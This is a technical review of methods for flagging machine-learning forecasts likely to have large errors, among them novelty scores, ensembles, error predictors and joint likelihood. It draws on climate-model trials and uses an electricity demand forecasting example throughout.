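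One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compare an input's likelihood with the likelihoods the model gives to ordinary data. Their test flagged the unfamiliar images in several cases where plain likelihood had failed. It would also flag the all-average day. However, in one forecasting experiment, input likelihood did not track error.

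### Distance to the nearest training case

A detector can measure how far a new input lies from the most similar training case, without estimating density. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) develops this into a complete procedure for environmental mapping, in which researchers train a model on measurements from a limited number of sites and use it to predict values across a whole continent.

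They standardise each input and multiply it by a weight for how much the model relies on it. To find the weight, they shuffle that input's values at random and record how much the model's error increases. The dissimilarity index of a new case k is then

DI_k = d_k / d̄,

where d_k is the distance from k to its nearest training case and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training cases. An index of 0 means that the new case is identical to a training case. Above 1, the new case is further from its nearest neighbour than training cases are from each other on average.

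Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off using cross-validation, in which modellers split the training data into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. They calculate the index of each training case using only neighbours from other groups, discard outliers and take the largest remaining value as the cut-off. They call the region where the index is below this cut-off the "area of applicability", because the average error measured in cross-validation should hold there.

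The procedure was tested in 972 simulations on a map of Europe, with 19 climate variables as inputs and models trained on 25 to 100 random sites. Inside the area of applicability, the models' errors matched the cross-validation error on average, and outside it they were much larger. In one example with 50 sites and a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. These figures imply that about 3% of the map lay outside, mostly in places such as the Alps and the Norwegian coast, whose climates differed most from those of the training sites.

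The index was less good at predicting the size of the error at a given place inside the area. Error estimates based on it explained on average only about 21% of the variation there. The simulations also favoured the method because the simulated quantity depended on climate in the same way everywhere. The new places therefore had unfamiliar inputs but no concept shift, which a score based only on inputs could not have detected.

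The cut-off depends heavily on how modellers split the data for cross-validation. In another example, Meyer and Pebesma used 500 training sites in 50 tight clusters. When they split the sites into random groups, each site's nearest neighbour was usually in its own cluster, so the cut-off was very low and most of Europe counted as unfamiliar. When they held out whole clusters, a much larger area counted as familiar, with a typical error of 0.046 instead of 0.022. Demand data are clustered in time in the same way, because 9 a.m. on a Tuesday closely resembles 8 a.m. on the same day. If the company split its data by random hours, it would set the cut-off far too low and flag almost everything. It should hold out whole weeks or longer.

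One similar training case is enough to give an input a low index, even if that case was an anomaly. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, notes that the index ignores how many training cases lie nearby. The software offers a separate measure of that number, which matters because a model learns little from a handful of cases. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *VLBM*, show mathematically that if unusual events make up a share ρ of the training data, their influence on each training step is at most proportional to ρ. A single earlier cold snap may therefore give the hill town's morning a low index even though the forecaster learned little about such mornings.

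Distances are also less useful when many inputs are irrelevant. Suppose again that a model has 100 unrelated, standardised inputs, only two of which affect its forecast. The squared distance between two ordinary days is about 200 and varies by about 28 by chance. A temperature four standard deviations below average adds only about 15, so the distance doesn't distinguish extreme cold from chance variation, even though a simple box would catch it.

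The weights in the dissimilarity index reduce this problem. In the 50-site example, the index's correlation with the actual error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without them. But weights from past data can mislead. If schools hardly ever closed during the training period, shuffling the closure data barely changes the model's error, so closures get a very low weight and the index will hardly change on a day when every school closes.

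### Random cuts and flexible boundaries

An isolation forest replaces distances with random cuts. It picks an input and a value at random, splits a sample of training cases at that value, and repeats until each case is on its own. Unusual cases need few cuts. With h(x) as the average number of cuts over many such trees, the score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c),

where c is the number of cuts expected on average, about 10.2 for samples of 256 cases. A case that is alone after four cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs the average number scores 0.5.

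The method is fast and does not depend on the units of the inputs. However, every cut lies within the range of the training data, so values beyond that range follow the same path through the trees. If the coldest training morning in the hill town was −15°C, a forecast of −16°C and a faulty reading of −40°C would get the same score, other things being equal. Irrelevant inputs are also a problem, because most of the random cuts fall on them.

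A one-class support vector machine draws a flexible boundary around the training data. It scores a new input by its similarity to selected training cases, known as support vectors:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Training sets the weights αᵢ, most of them to zero, and the detector flags an input x when f(x) falls below a cut-off. The setting γ determines how close a training case must be to x to count towards f(x). If γ is too large, the detector flags inputs that fall in the gaps between training cases, and if it is too small, the detector fails to flag conditions the training data never covered.

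### A trial inside a climate model

In 2023, a group of climate modellers published an unusually complete trial of a one-class support vector machine. Their physics-based model divided the atmosphere into columns about 200 km wide. At every step, a neural network corrected the temperature, humidity and wind in each column to bring the results closer to those of a model with a 3 km grid. The corrected state became the input for the next step, so a bad correction could push the simulation further and further from the conditions in the training data.

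The group trained the network and the detector on the same 2,834,611 columns from one simulated year. The detector's input was the temperature and humidity at 79 heights, or 158 numbers per column. They set γ to 4/79 and kept about 16,000 support vectors. Their cut-off flagged none of the training columns and 2.6% of columns held back for testing. When the detector flagged a column during a simulation, the software switched off the network's correction there without involving a person and let the physics-based model continue alone.

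The group ran each version of the corrected model for a simulated year with four copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. The table gives average errors compared with the 3 km model.

| Version | Columns flagged | Temperature, upper air (K) | Temperature, lower air (K) | Rain (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
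| Correction always on | – | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Box, temperature only | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Support vector machine, temperature only | 5.0% | 2.84 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Support vector machine, temperature and humidity | 20.6% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

Without a detector, the correction improved the results for the lower air and rain but worsened them for the upper air and water vapour. The detector that used both temperature and humidity kept the improvements and removed the damage. Upper-air temperature errors fell by 62% and water vapour errors by 30%. The worst of the four runs improved by up to 60%, depending on the quantity measured, and the best run stayed about the same.

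The choice of inputs mattered as much as the method. Temperatures in the upper air drifted by 5 to 10 degrees, but weather varies so much that a detector using only temperature still counted most of these columns as familiar. Adding humidity allowed the detector to recognize them as unusual. The box almost never flagged an input, partly because it could not detect odd combinations like the hot day after low demand.

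A flag rate of 21% was practical only because the response was automatic. At that rate, the electricity company's staff would have to review 210 districts a day, which would take more than ten hours of reading. Much of the 21% probably came from the simulation's drift, since the detector flagged only 2.6% of the held-back columns. The simulation reuses its output as input, which a day-ahead demand forecast does only when it uses its predictions for earlier hours to predict later ones.

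The trial measured yearly averages, so it shows that switching off the correction in flagged columns helped overall, but not that the correction was wrong in each of them. A detector can also hide a software fault. A preliminary version of the study from 2022 reported that the detector stabilized an unstable simulation. The group then found that their software was applying the wind corrections upside down, with the value for the lowest level going to the highest. Once they fixed this, the wind corrections no longer made the simulation unstable, even without a detector. If a detector flags a large share of cases, someone should look for a fault before relying on the fallback.

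### Distances inside a network

A neural network turns its input, layer by layer, into internal values called features, and the last layer computes the forecast from them. A detector can measure Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances between these features instead of between raw inputs. This seems to solve the problem of irrelevant inputs, because the network learns during training which inputs matter.

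Mahalanobis distance scores an input by how unusual its features are. Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong approach, because training does not reward a network for learning features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, and is 0.5 for random scores.

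They also tested how much such a detector could improve if it were tuned to the unfamiliar images it would face. For four larger networks, they chose the number of feature combinations that worked best on a given set of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a choice that helped with one set made the detector worse on others, so nobody could make the right choice in advance. Even a classifier trained directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the hardest sets. Larger networks and more training data did not remove the basic problem.

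Li and colleagues judge detectors by whether they recognise a different source of data, so some of their objections matter less for reviewing forecasts. But the overlap between cat and dog features matters just as much. Two days with the same features get the same forecast and the same detector score, however much their demand differs. A model trained in years when humidity didn't affect demand may have no feature for humidity, so a feature-based detector would give no warning on the first day when it did.

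### Evidence from time series

Most of this research uses images, and the results do not reliably hold for time series, which are measurements taken over time. *TS-OOD* (2025) tested general-purpose detectors on time series, taking the familiar and unfamiliar cases from the same dataset so that the detectors could not rely on superficial differences. Most of the detectors were unreliable, but those that modelled a network's deeper features looked more promising.

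*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) reports better results on an easier task, recognising series from a different dataset. When the other dataset was of a similar kind, Mahalanobis distance on the features of an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.54 for the classifier's own confidence and 0.94 for a network designed for detection. On audio data, the ordinary features reached 0.75 and the specialised network 0.95. But these are classifiers, and telling one dataset from another is very different from picking out the winter mornings on which a demand forecast will fail.

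Features from a forecaster can fail to separate unusual inputs from normal ones. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) fed an isolation forest with features from TimesFM, a forecaster that Google trained on a large collection of time series. On data from a water distribution system, the features of normal and abnormal periods overlapped, and the detector did far worse than simple baselines. TimesFM handles one series at a time, so its features may have missed unusual relationships between sensors.

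The order of values in a time series can be unusual even when each value is normal. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, point out that most time-series detectors score each moment separately. For arc welding, they instead trained a network to predict each part of the electrical signal from the parts before it, and used its prediction error as the novelty score. When they trained on one type of joint and tested on another, this score worked better than the alternatives they tried, including the classifier's confidence.

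In a factory, the detector's flag would trigger retraining, not a review. One measure of the detector's success also increases when the quality predictor does worse on the unfamiliar joint, so a high value does not mean the detector caught more mistakes. An electricity company could use the same kind of score on the past two weeks of demand to help it notice a weekday when demand follows a weekend pattern.

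### Seasons and trends

A detector trained on too short a history will flag ordinary seasons as unusual. If the training data run from January to November, it may flag all of December. The climate modellers similarly expected some false alarms because their one year of training data did not contain every realistic state of the atmosphere. Even with enough years of data, problems can arise if the company numbers the days from 1 to 365, because this puts New Year's Eve and New Year's Day as far apart as two days can be. A common solution is to encode each date as a sine and a cosine, which places the days around a circle so that these two are next to each other.

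Slow growth is harder to deal with. Suppose new buildings in the hot city raise demand by one standard deviation over several years, while temperatures stay the same. Demand is then slightly too high for the temperature on almost every day. With the correlation of 0.9, the share of ordinary days above the 9.2 cut-off rises from 1% to 29%. The forecaster uses recent demand as an input, so it can follow the growth and may still do well. If it does, nearly all these flags are false alarms.

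The company can express demand relative to the past year's average, or update the detector's reference data regularly. Both remove the false alarms but also hide slow changes that might matter, so it is sensible to check for trends separately. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) does this for a forecaster that looks up similar patterns from the past. It converts the series into short strings of symbols and measures what share of them never occurred in training, and it uses a standard statistical test to look for a trend. The resulting rule was right on both datasets used to test it, but the statistics were very poor predictors of how much the look-up would help.

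### When the training data are a vast collection

All these methods require the company to know what data the forecaster was trained on, and companies often no longer know this. Forecasters such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai learn from huge collections of time series from many fields, and companies then use them on their own data without retraining. Even specialists can lose track of what the collections contain. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators accidentally tested three models on datasets the models had been trained on.

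An input can also be partly in the training data. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) examines daily records from American rain gauges, some of which were in Chronos's training collection. A gauge outside the collection was typically only 39 km from one inside it, and the two had recorded many of the same storms. Whether the outside gauge's record counts as new depends on how "new" is defined.

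Whether a case was in the training data may matter less than one would expect, because a model can train on a case without learning anything specific from it. In one study, Chronos forecast gauges from its training collection no better than neighbouring ones. After adjusting for how difficult each record was, the researchers put any advantage at no more than about 5% of the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. They estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in only about one training sample. When they added copies of particular series to the training data, most of the models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions before they forecast those series measurably better, and one showed no effect after 320.

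The same study shows that an unfamiliar input can be easy to forecast. Rainfall records from June 2024 onwards, after the models were built, differed slightly from those of 2010 to 2014, and a simple statistic distinguished the two periods somewhat better than chance (AUROC about 0.61). But one version of Chronos had a loss about 8% lower on the newer records, so a detector based on that statistic would have tended to send the easier cases to a reviewer.

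Some forecasting models are trained only on artificial data. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained models on about a billion artificial series, and these models beat strong statistical methods on a varied benchmark of real data. Every real input is literally new to such a model, so checking for an exact match with the training data is no longer useful.

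A company that uses a pretrained forecaster can still calculate a novelty score by comparing new inputs with its own past cases instead of the training data, provided it has both the forecast and the true value for those cases. A low score then means that the company has already seen how the forecaster performs in similar conditions. The forecaster may have performed badly in them, so the company also has to check the errors. For the hill town, the company would have a reason to flag the forecast if the nearest past mornings were all mild, and a stronger reason if they included a dozen cold mornings on which the forecast was consistently 6% too low.

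## What can the forecast itself reveal about its likely error?

Most unusual cases have no record of past errors in similar conditions. For these, the company can calculate a task-aware score, which uses the forecast as well as the input to estimate how likely a large error is.

The company can judge a forecast's likely error in four main ways. It can compare several forecasts from an ensemble, train a second model to predict the first one's errors, compare the forecast with one made by a different method, or estimate how plausible the input and the forecast are as a pair. All four work before the deadline, whereas error monitoring has to wait for the true values.

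### Spread within an ensemble

To build an ensemble from a single design, developers usually train the same network several times, with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order. The average of the copies' outputs serves as the forecast and their spread as the score. The copies should agree only where the training data determine the answer. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that the spread involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. It reveals an unfamiliar input only if the copies' outputs for that input differ, and users have to check whether they do.

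Suppose five copies of the hill town's model forecast peaks of 61, 62, 62, 62 and 63 MW, and the true peak is 66 MW. For M copies with average ȳ, the squared error splits into two parts:

(1/M) Σ (ŷₘ − y)² = (ȳ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (ŷₘ − ȳ)².

The left side is the average squared error of the individual copies, here 16.4. The right side adds the squared error of the average forecast, 16, to the spread, 0.4. Before the meter readings arrive, the company can calculate only the spread, and an error that all the copies share does not affect the spread. The five copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones shared such an error.

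The spread can be a poor guide to error. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three copies of a model that predicts what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block across a floor. In familiar conditions, disagreement among the copies ranked errors one step ahead fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the copies built on their own earlier predictions, the ranking fell to near chance.

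The researchers then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The prediction error became 2.79 times as large, while disagreement fell by 23%. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary runs, the detector flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which does not affect how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

The slippery floor is a form of concept shift, because the same push now leads to a different movement. Recent camera frames showed the block sliding further, but when Khan and Šiljak altered parts of the input, they found that the copies did not use information about how the block had responded to earlier pushes. Because none of the copies used this evidence, it could not make their predictions differ, and Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more diverse ensemble to solve the problem. They studied a single simulated task,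 and their copies had much less training than the published model they were based on, although the explanation also held for the published model.

When operators create an ensemble by altering the starting conditions, its spread depends partly on the method they use. Almeida and colleagues compared four methods. For temperature, rain and wind one day ahead, the choice of method explained 30 to 50% of the variation in spread but less than 10% of the variation in accuracy. An operator can therefore widen an ensemble considerably without making it much more accurate, so a company should compare the spread with past errors before using it to raise flags. The ensembles were also worse at predicting when rarer extremes would occur.

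Disagreement also misses uncertainty that all the copies share. If five copies each give a 50% chance that the steelworks will run its furnace tomorrow, they agree perfectly, but the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that, in simulated classification tasks where reviewers could check the same number of cases with either measure, disagreement alone caught fewer errors than entropy, which measures how uncertain the average prediction is.

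Forecasters of quantities can include both kinds of uncertainty if each copy gives a variance σₘ² as well as a value:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (ŷₘ − ȳ)².

The average of the copies' own variances mostly reflects chance, and the disagreement between copies reflects lack of data. Flagging by their sum should catch more large errors, but many of the extra ones will be like the steelworks, where a reviewer can only guess. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* has the same limitation, since it counts the errors that reach reviewers, whether or not reviewers correct them.

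### A second model that predicts the error

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the forecaster's error from the input, and to flag a forecast when the predicted error is above a limit. To collect errors for this training, the company fits the forecaster on part of the historical data and uses it to forecast the remaining days. The errors have to come from days outside the forecaster's training data because a model usually fits its own training data better than new data.

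An early version came from climate modelling. In *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes* (2008), Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues trained a network to imitate the part of a climate model that calculates how sunlight heats the atmosphere. The network was about 20 times as fast as the original but occasionally made very large errors.

The researchers therefore trained a second network on the same inputs, more than 200 numbers for each column of air, to predict the first network's root-mean-square error over all heights. When the predicted error exceeded about the mean plus two standard deviations, the software used the original physical calculation instead. They called the combination a "compound parameterization".

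On more than 100,000 test cases, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87. The software rejected fewer than 1% of the network's outputs, but this reduced the worst underestimate of heating from 46.1 to 9.2 degrees per day. The typical error hardly changed, falling from 0.19 to 0.17 degrees per day. In a 50-year simulation, errors roughly doubled for a time around year 24 without the check, but not with it.

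Krasnopolsky and colleagues consider correcting the first network better in principle than predicting its errors with a second, but hardly possible in practice, because the errors come from rare parts of an input space with too many dimensions to cover. Their second network predicted only the size of an error, not whether the heating was too high or too low, so the software needed a fallback.

Unlike a demand forecaster, they could run the physical calculation on any input to get the right answer, so they could produce as many examples of errors as they liked. An electricity company has only the errors that have already occurred, and few of those come from record cold mornings.

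The method's main weakness is that the error predictor is itself a learned model and can fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the forecaster. If its output drifted towards a constant on such inputs, as outputs did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, it would predict an average error on the days when the forecast was worst.

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, built the error predictor into the forecasting network. Their network calculates the effects of rising air and storm clouds in a climate model, and a second set of outputs predicts the network's own loss. The software converts the predicted loss to a percentile q of the losses predicted on validation data, then mixes the network's answer with that of a conventional scheme. In one setting, the network's weight λ is 1 up to the 20th percentile and 0 from the 60th, and in between it is

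λ = 1 − (q − 20) / (60 − 20).

At the 40th percentile, each scheme contributes half. Several mixed versions simulated the climate better than the conventional scheme alone, particularly rainfall statistics. Heuer and colleagues concede that a separate novelty detector, like the support vector machine in the 2023 climate-model trial, might be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but their approach is easier to implement.

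They also note that the predicted error can reflect chance as well as a lack of data. An electricity company that ranked districts by predicted error would therefore put the steelworks district near the top every day. Dividing each district's predicted error by its usual error would leave more places near the top for districts where something has changed.

### Checks on Australian site forecasts

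Weather forecasters at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tried simpler ways of using past errors. Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024), in *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, used a model made of decision trees to adapt the bureau's gridded forecasts to 11 weather stations. Energy companies want such forecasts to predict demand. The researchers retrained the model each week on the previous nine weeks, and added three checks to its same-day forecasts:

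- **Range:** The check flagged a forecast if the model's most important input was outside its range in the training data. Decision trees of this kind cannot extrapolate. This happened in about 0.5% of cases.
- **Groups with large errors:** A separate decision tree divided the training cases into groups, for example by wind and time of day. The check flagged new cases in groups whose error was at least twice the overall error, about 7.3% of cases on average.
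- **Similar cases:** The check found the three most similar training cases and flagged the forecast if the model had done very badly on them.

Together, the checks flagged about 5 to 10% of forecasts, which had a root mean square error 1.1 to 1.5 times the average for their site. A share f of forecasts with an error k times the average accounts for f · k² of the total squared error. The flagged forecasts would therefore contain at most about 23% of the squared error, if 10% were flagged and the error ratio was 1.5. With 5% flagged and a ratio of 1.1, they would contain about 6%, barely more than the 5% expected from a random selection.

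The result may be weak because the checks based on past errors used errors from the model's own training data. Han and colleagues wanted automatic checks that needed few resources, and did not expect them to catch everything. They show examples of misses and false alarms. They also point out that a flag does not indicate whether the gridded forecast would be better. On 15 January 2023, for instance, the checks flagged a minimum temperature forecast that was closer to the true value than the gridded forecast was.

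### Disagreement with a physical or simple forecast

The models in an ensemble can all make the same mistakes, so it helps to also compare the learned forecast with a physical model or a simple statistical rule, which is less likely to share them. For the hill town, a straight line fitted to demand and temperature on cold days might extend to 67 MW while the learned model forecasts 62 MW. The company can flag a case when this gap is unusually large for that district.

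How much the gap reveals depends on how good the second forecast is and how often both are wrong together. Let σₘ be the typical error of the learned model, σ_b the typical error of the second forecast, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If neither is too high or too low on average, the correlation between the gap and the learned model's error is

(σₘ − ρσ_b) / √(σₘ² + σ_b² − 2ρσₘσ_b).

If the learned forecast and a second forecast both have typical errors of 2%, and those errors are unrelated, the gap between the forecasts has a correlation of 0.71 with the learned forecast's error. If the second forecast is a rough rule with a typical error of 5%, this correlation falls to 0.37, because most large gaps now come from the rule's mistakes. If the two forecasts' errors also have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, the gap's correlation with the learned forecast's error falls to zero.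 Averaging the two forecasts then cannot improve on the learned forecast, and the gap is useless as a warning.

Different models' errors often coincide. If the hill town's thermometer sticks at 15°C, the learned model and the straight line both use the wrong temperature. On the first morning of the French lockdown, a rule that repeated the previous week's demand would have agreed closely with a learned model, and both would have been wrong.

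A physical model's forecast is not necessarily an independent check either, if the learned model takes it as an input. In March 2023, the dew point at one of the Australian stations suddenly dropped below anything in the nine weeks of training data. Han and colleagues report that their model's forecast was much too high and that the gridded forecast was also too high. Because both errors were in the same direction, the gap between the forecasts would be smaller than the learned model's error. The researchers compared the accuracy of the two forecasts but did not test whether the gap predicted errors.

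A company with past forecasts from both methods and the true values can easily check whether the learned model's errors were larger on days when the two forecasts were far apart. Averaging over all days may hide the cases where this comparison is most useful. For example, a rough rule can be a poor guide on normal days but a good one in extreme cold, if it extrapolates to those temperatures and the learned model does not.

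### Reconstructing the input or the forecast

Another group of checks tests whether the forecaster's output is consistent with its input. For a model of ocean waves, Krasnopolsky and colleagues trained one network to calculate how waves exchange energy and another to reconstruct the input from the first network's output. On familiar inputs, the reconstruction should be close to the original. When the difference was large, the model ran the original physical calculation. The simulated waves grew properly only with this check.

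The round trip works only if the output contains enough information to recover the input. A demand forecast of 24 values does not, because many different combinations of weather and past demand lead to the same forecast.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, instead trained an additional part of a network to reconstruct the network's own forecasts of movement. A poor reconstruction means that the forecast is unlike those the network produced in training. They combined this with a second score, the variance among repeated forecasts made with random parts of the network switched off. This technique, known as Monte Carlo dropout, is a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. They tested the method on a simulated ferry and a simulated office robot.

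Each score has a threshold at its mean on ordinary data plus a chosen number of standard deviations, such as three. This gives four possible results:

| | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low reconstruction error** | Familiar, confident | Familiar, uncertain |
| **High reconstruction error** | Unfamiliar, confident | Unfamiliar, uncertain |

Isaku and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or monitoring them further, and letting the robot respond automatically to confident detections of unfamiliar conditions.

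On the ferry, the method distinguished periods with wind, waves and currents from calm periods with an AUROC of 0.975. For the office robot, where the disturbance was noise in its position sensor, the AUROC was 0.965. Most of the ferry forecasts with a high reconstruction error also had a high variance. For the office robot, reconstruction error marked 51% of forecasts as unfamiliar, but variance never passed its threshold.

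These figures measure how well the method recognised disturbed periods, which is easier than identifying forecasts with large errors. Reconstruction can also miss unfamiliar data, because networks that are flexible enough can sometimes reconstruct it with little error (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026). And if the forecasting model produces an ordinary-looking forecast from a strange input, a check that reconstructs only the forecast has nothing unusual to detect.

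### The joint likelihood of input and forecast

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) develops a score based on both the input and the forecast. The score estimates p(x, ŷ), how often inputs like x occur with outcomes like ŷ in the training data, whereas a density detector estimates only p(x), how common the input is.

Their argument for linking this to error starts from what training does. A forecaster learns by minimising its average loss over the training distribution:

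average loss = ∫∫ ℓ(y, ŷ(x)) · p(x, y) dx dy,

where ℓ is the loss on one case. A large loss on a rare pair adds little to this average, while even a moderate loss on a common pair adds a lot. Raonić and colleagues assume that training evens out these contributions, so that ℓ · p is about the same everywhere. Calling that constant ε and taking logarithms gives

log ℓ ≈ log ε − log p(x, y).

The true value y is unknown at forecast time, so they replace it with the forecast:

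log ℓ ≈ log ε − log p(x, ŷ).

According to this formula, a pair that is ten times rarer should have ten times the loss.

The derivation assumes that the training cases are independent draws from one distribution, that training spreads the loss evenly in the sense above, and that the forecast is close to the truth. The first assumption fails for demand data because neighbouring days share the same weather. The second may not hold, because some situations are harder to learn than others. The third fails when the forecast is badly wrong, which is when a detector matters most. Raonić and colleagues call the link a heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

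The score can be split into two parts:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

The added part, p(ŷ | x), measures how typical the forecast is for that input. Raonić and colleagues show why it matters with a curve that rises slowly for negative x and oscillates rapidly for positive x. The training data contain equal numbers of both, so p(x) is the same on each side. The network learns the slow half well, but on the fast half it predicts values near the average. Unlike p(x), the joint likelihood reflects this difference in difficulty. It is high along the slow curve and low on the fast side, where the outcomes are spread over a much larger area.

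### How a diffusion model supplies the likelihood

To estimate p(x, y), the researchers train a diffusion model on true pairs of inputs and outcomes, without using the forecaster. They add random noise to the pairs and train a network to remove it. They can then use the network to calculate the score function s, which gives the direction in which a noisy pair z would become more likely.

To score a new case, the software combines the input with the forecast and follows the pair step by step from clean data to pure noise, according to

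dz/dt = −½ σₜ² s(z, t),

where σₜ sets the noise level at step t. The likelihood of the resulting noise is known, because it follows a bell curve. The software then corrects for how much the path stretched or squeezed the space around the pair:

log p₀(z₀) = log p_T(z_T) − ∫ ½ σₜ² (∇ · s) dt.

The detector's cut-off comes from a small number of cases from the training distribution, 32 in one experiment. The researchers calculate the median and the standard deviation of their log-likelihoods and flag any new case below

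median − 1.5 × standard deviation.

If the scores followed a bell curve, this cut-off would flag about 7% of familiar cases, or 67 of the company's 1,000 districts on an ordinary day. With only four cases, the cut-off was so strict that it flagged many more forecasts, but it became steadier as the number of cases grew to 128.

### How well the joint likelihood worked

Raonić and colleagues count an error as large if it exceeds 95% of the errors on the cases used to set the cut-off. Their main text uses "false positive" both for a flagged forecast with a small error (a false alarm) and for an unflagged forecast with a large error (a miss). Their appendix defines it as the second, and the published rates fit that definition. The table restates their results as misses and false alarms, with false alarms calculated as the remainder.

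| Task | Correct decisions | False alarms | Misses | Share of large errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 85.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Fluid flow, trained on one type | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fluid flow, trained on a mixture | 94.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Humidity | 95.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Brain tumour outlines | 74.3% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 25.3% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all test cases. Averaged over the five tasks, the joint likelihood led to the right decision 89.9% of the time. Four other scores from a diffusion model of the same pairs averaged between 85.7% and 88.6%, and three of them did better than the likelihood on humidity. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from including the forecast, whichever score is used.

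The humidity test is the closest to everyday forecasting. The researchers trained a model to forecast humidity near the ground 12 hours ahead, using South American data from 2016 to 2021. They tested it on 2023 data from South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa, and Asia. The forecasts were best in South America, moderately good in Australia and Oceania, and poor in Africa and Asia. The detector flagged most of the Australian cases and all of the African and Asian ones.

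This test varied the region but not the rarity of the weather, so it did not examine whether the score picks out an exceptionally humid day in South America among thousands of ordinary ones. The published rates also imply that about 74% of the test cases had large errors, so flagging every case would have been right that often, whereas bad forecasts are a small minority in the company's data.

The fluid-flow test with mixed training data gives the best evidence for considering the forecast as well as the input. The researchers trained on three types of simulated flow and tested on six. Using the likelihood of the input alone, the detector made the right decision in only 40.4% of cases and missed 52% of the large errors. NS-Sines, the type of flow with the highest input likelihoods, also had very large errors.

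NS-Sines was one of the three types in the training data, so its inputs were familiar. The forecaster still did badly on it because the flow is so complex that the forecaster needed many more examples. A novelty score cannot detect this kind of failure, but the joint likelihood did. The researchers left NS-Sines out of the cases they used to set the cut-off because they already knew its errors were large. Including its low scores would probably have lowered the cut-off and let more bad forecasts through. To do the same, a company would first have to find such groups in its past errors, and could then flag them with a simple rule.

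### Where the joint likelihood can fail

When the input contains far more numbers than the forecast, it can dominate their joint likelihood. Raonić and colleagues found this with CIFAR-10 and SVHN photographs, where the joint likelihood at first failed in the same way as the likelihood of the input alone. They reduced the problem by adding noise to the predicted label when the classifier was unsure, but the two sets of scores still overlapped substantially. A model that uses 336 hours of past demand to forecast the next 24 could have the same problem.

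The score is also reliable only if the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. On the first morning of the French lockdown, the input and forecast together would have resembled earlier pairs, so the detector would not have flagged the forecast.

A company also cannot use the score to choose between forecasters. In the wave experiment, one network received higher likelihoods than two others but made larger errors. The likelihoods were meaningful only for comparing forecasts from the same network.

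If true values are available for some of the new cases, people can use the score to estimate the error as well as to flag inputs. Raonić and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a · exp(−b · score) + c to about 64 such cases. The estimated error was 0.21 for one wave forecast, against an actual error of 0.227, and 0.578 for an NS-Sines forecast, against an actual 0.451. The hill town's company could not fit such a curve for record cold before its first record-cold morning, because the fit needs true values from those conditions.

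## How many forecasts should be flagged?

The hill town's forecast went to a reviewer because its score of 0.93 passed the company's threshold of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.95, the company would have saved the reviewer some time but released a forecast that was 6% too low. A threshold of 0.50 might have flagged hundreds of districts. To choose a threshold, the company has to weigh the cost of a review against its likely savings.

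### Weighing a review against an error

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers from 1957 and 1970, for systems that sort cases into classes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount, c, for declining to answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, write that under Chow's rule the system should decline when the probability that its best answer is right is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

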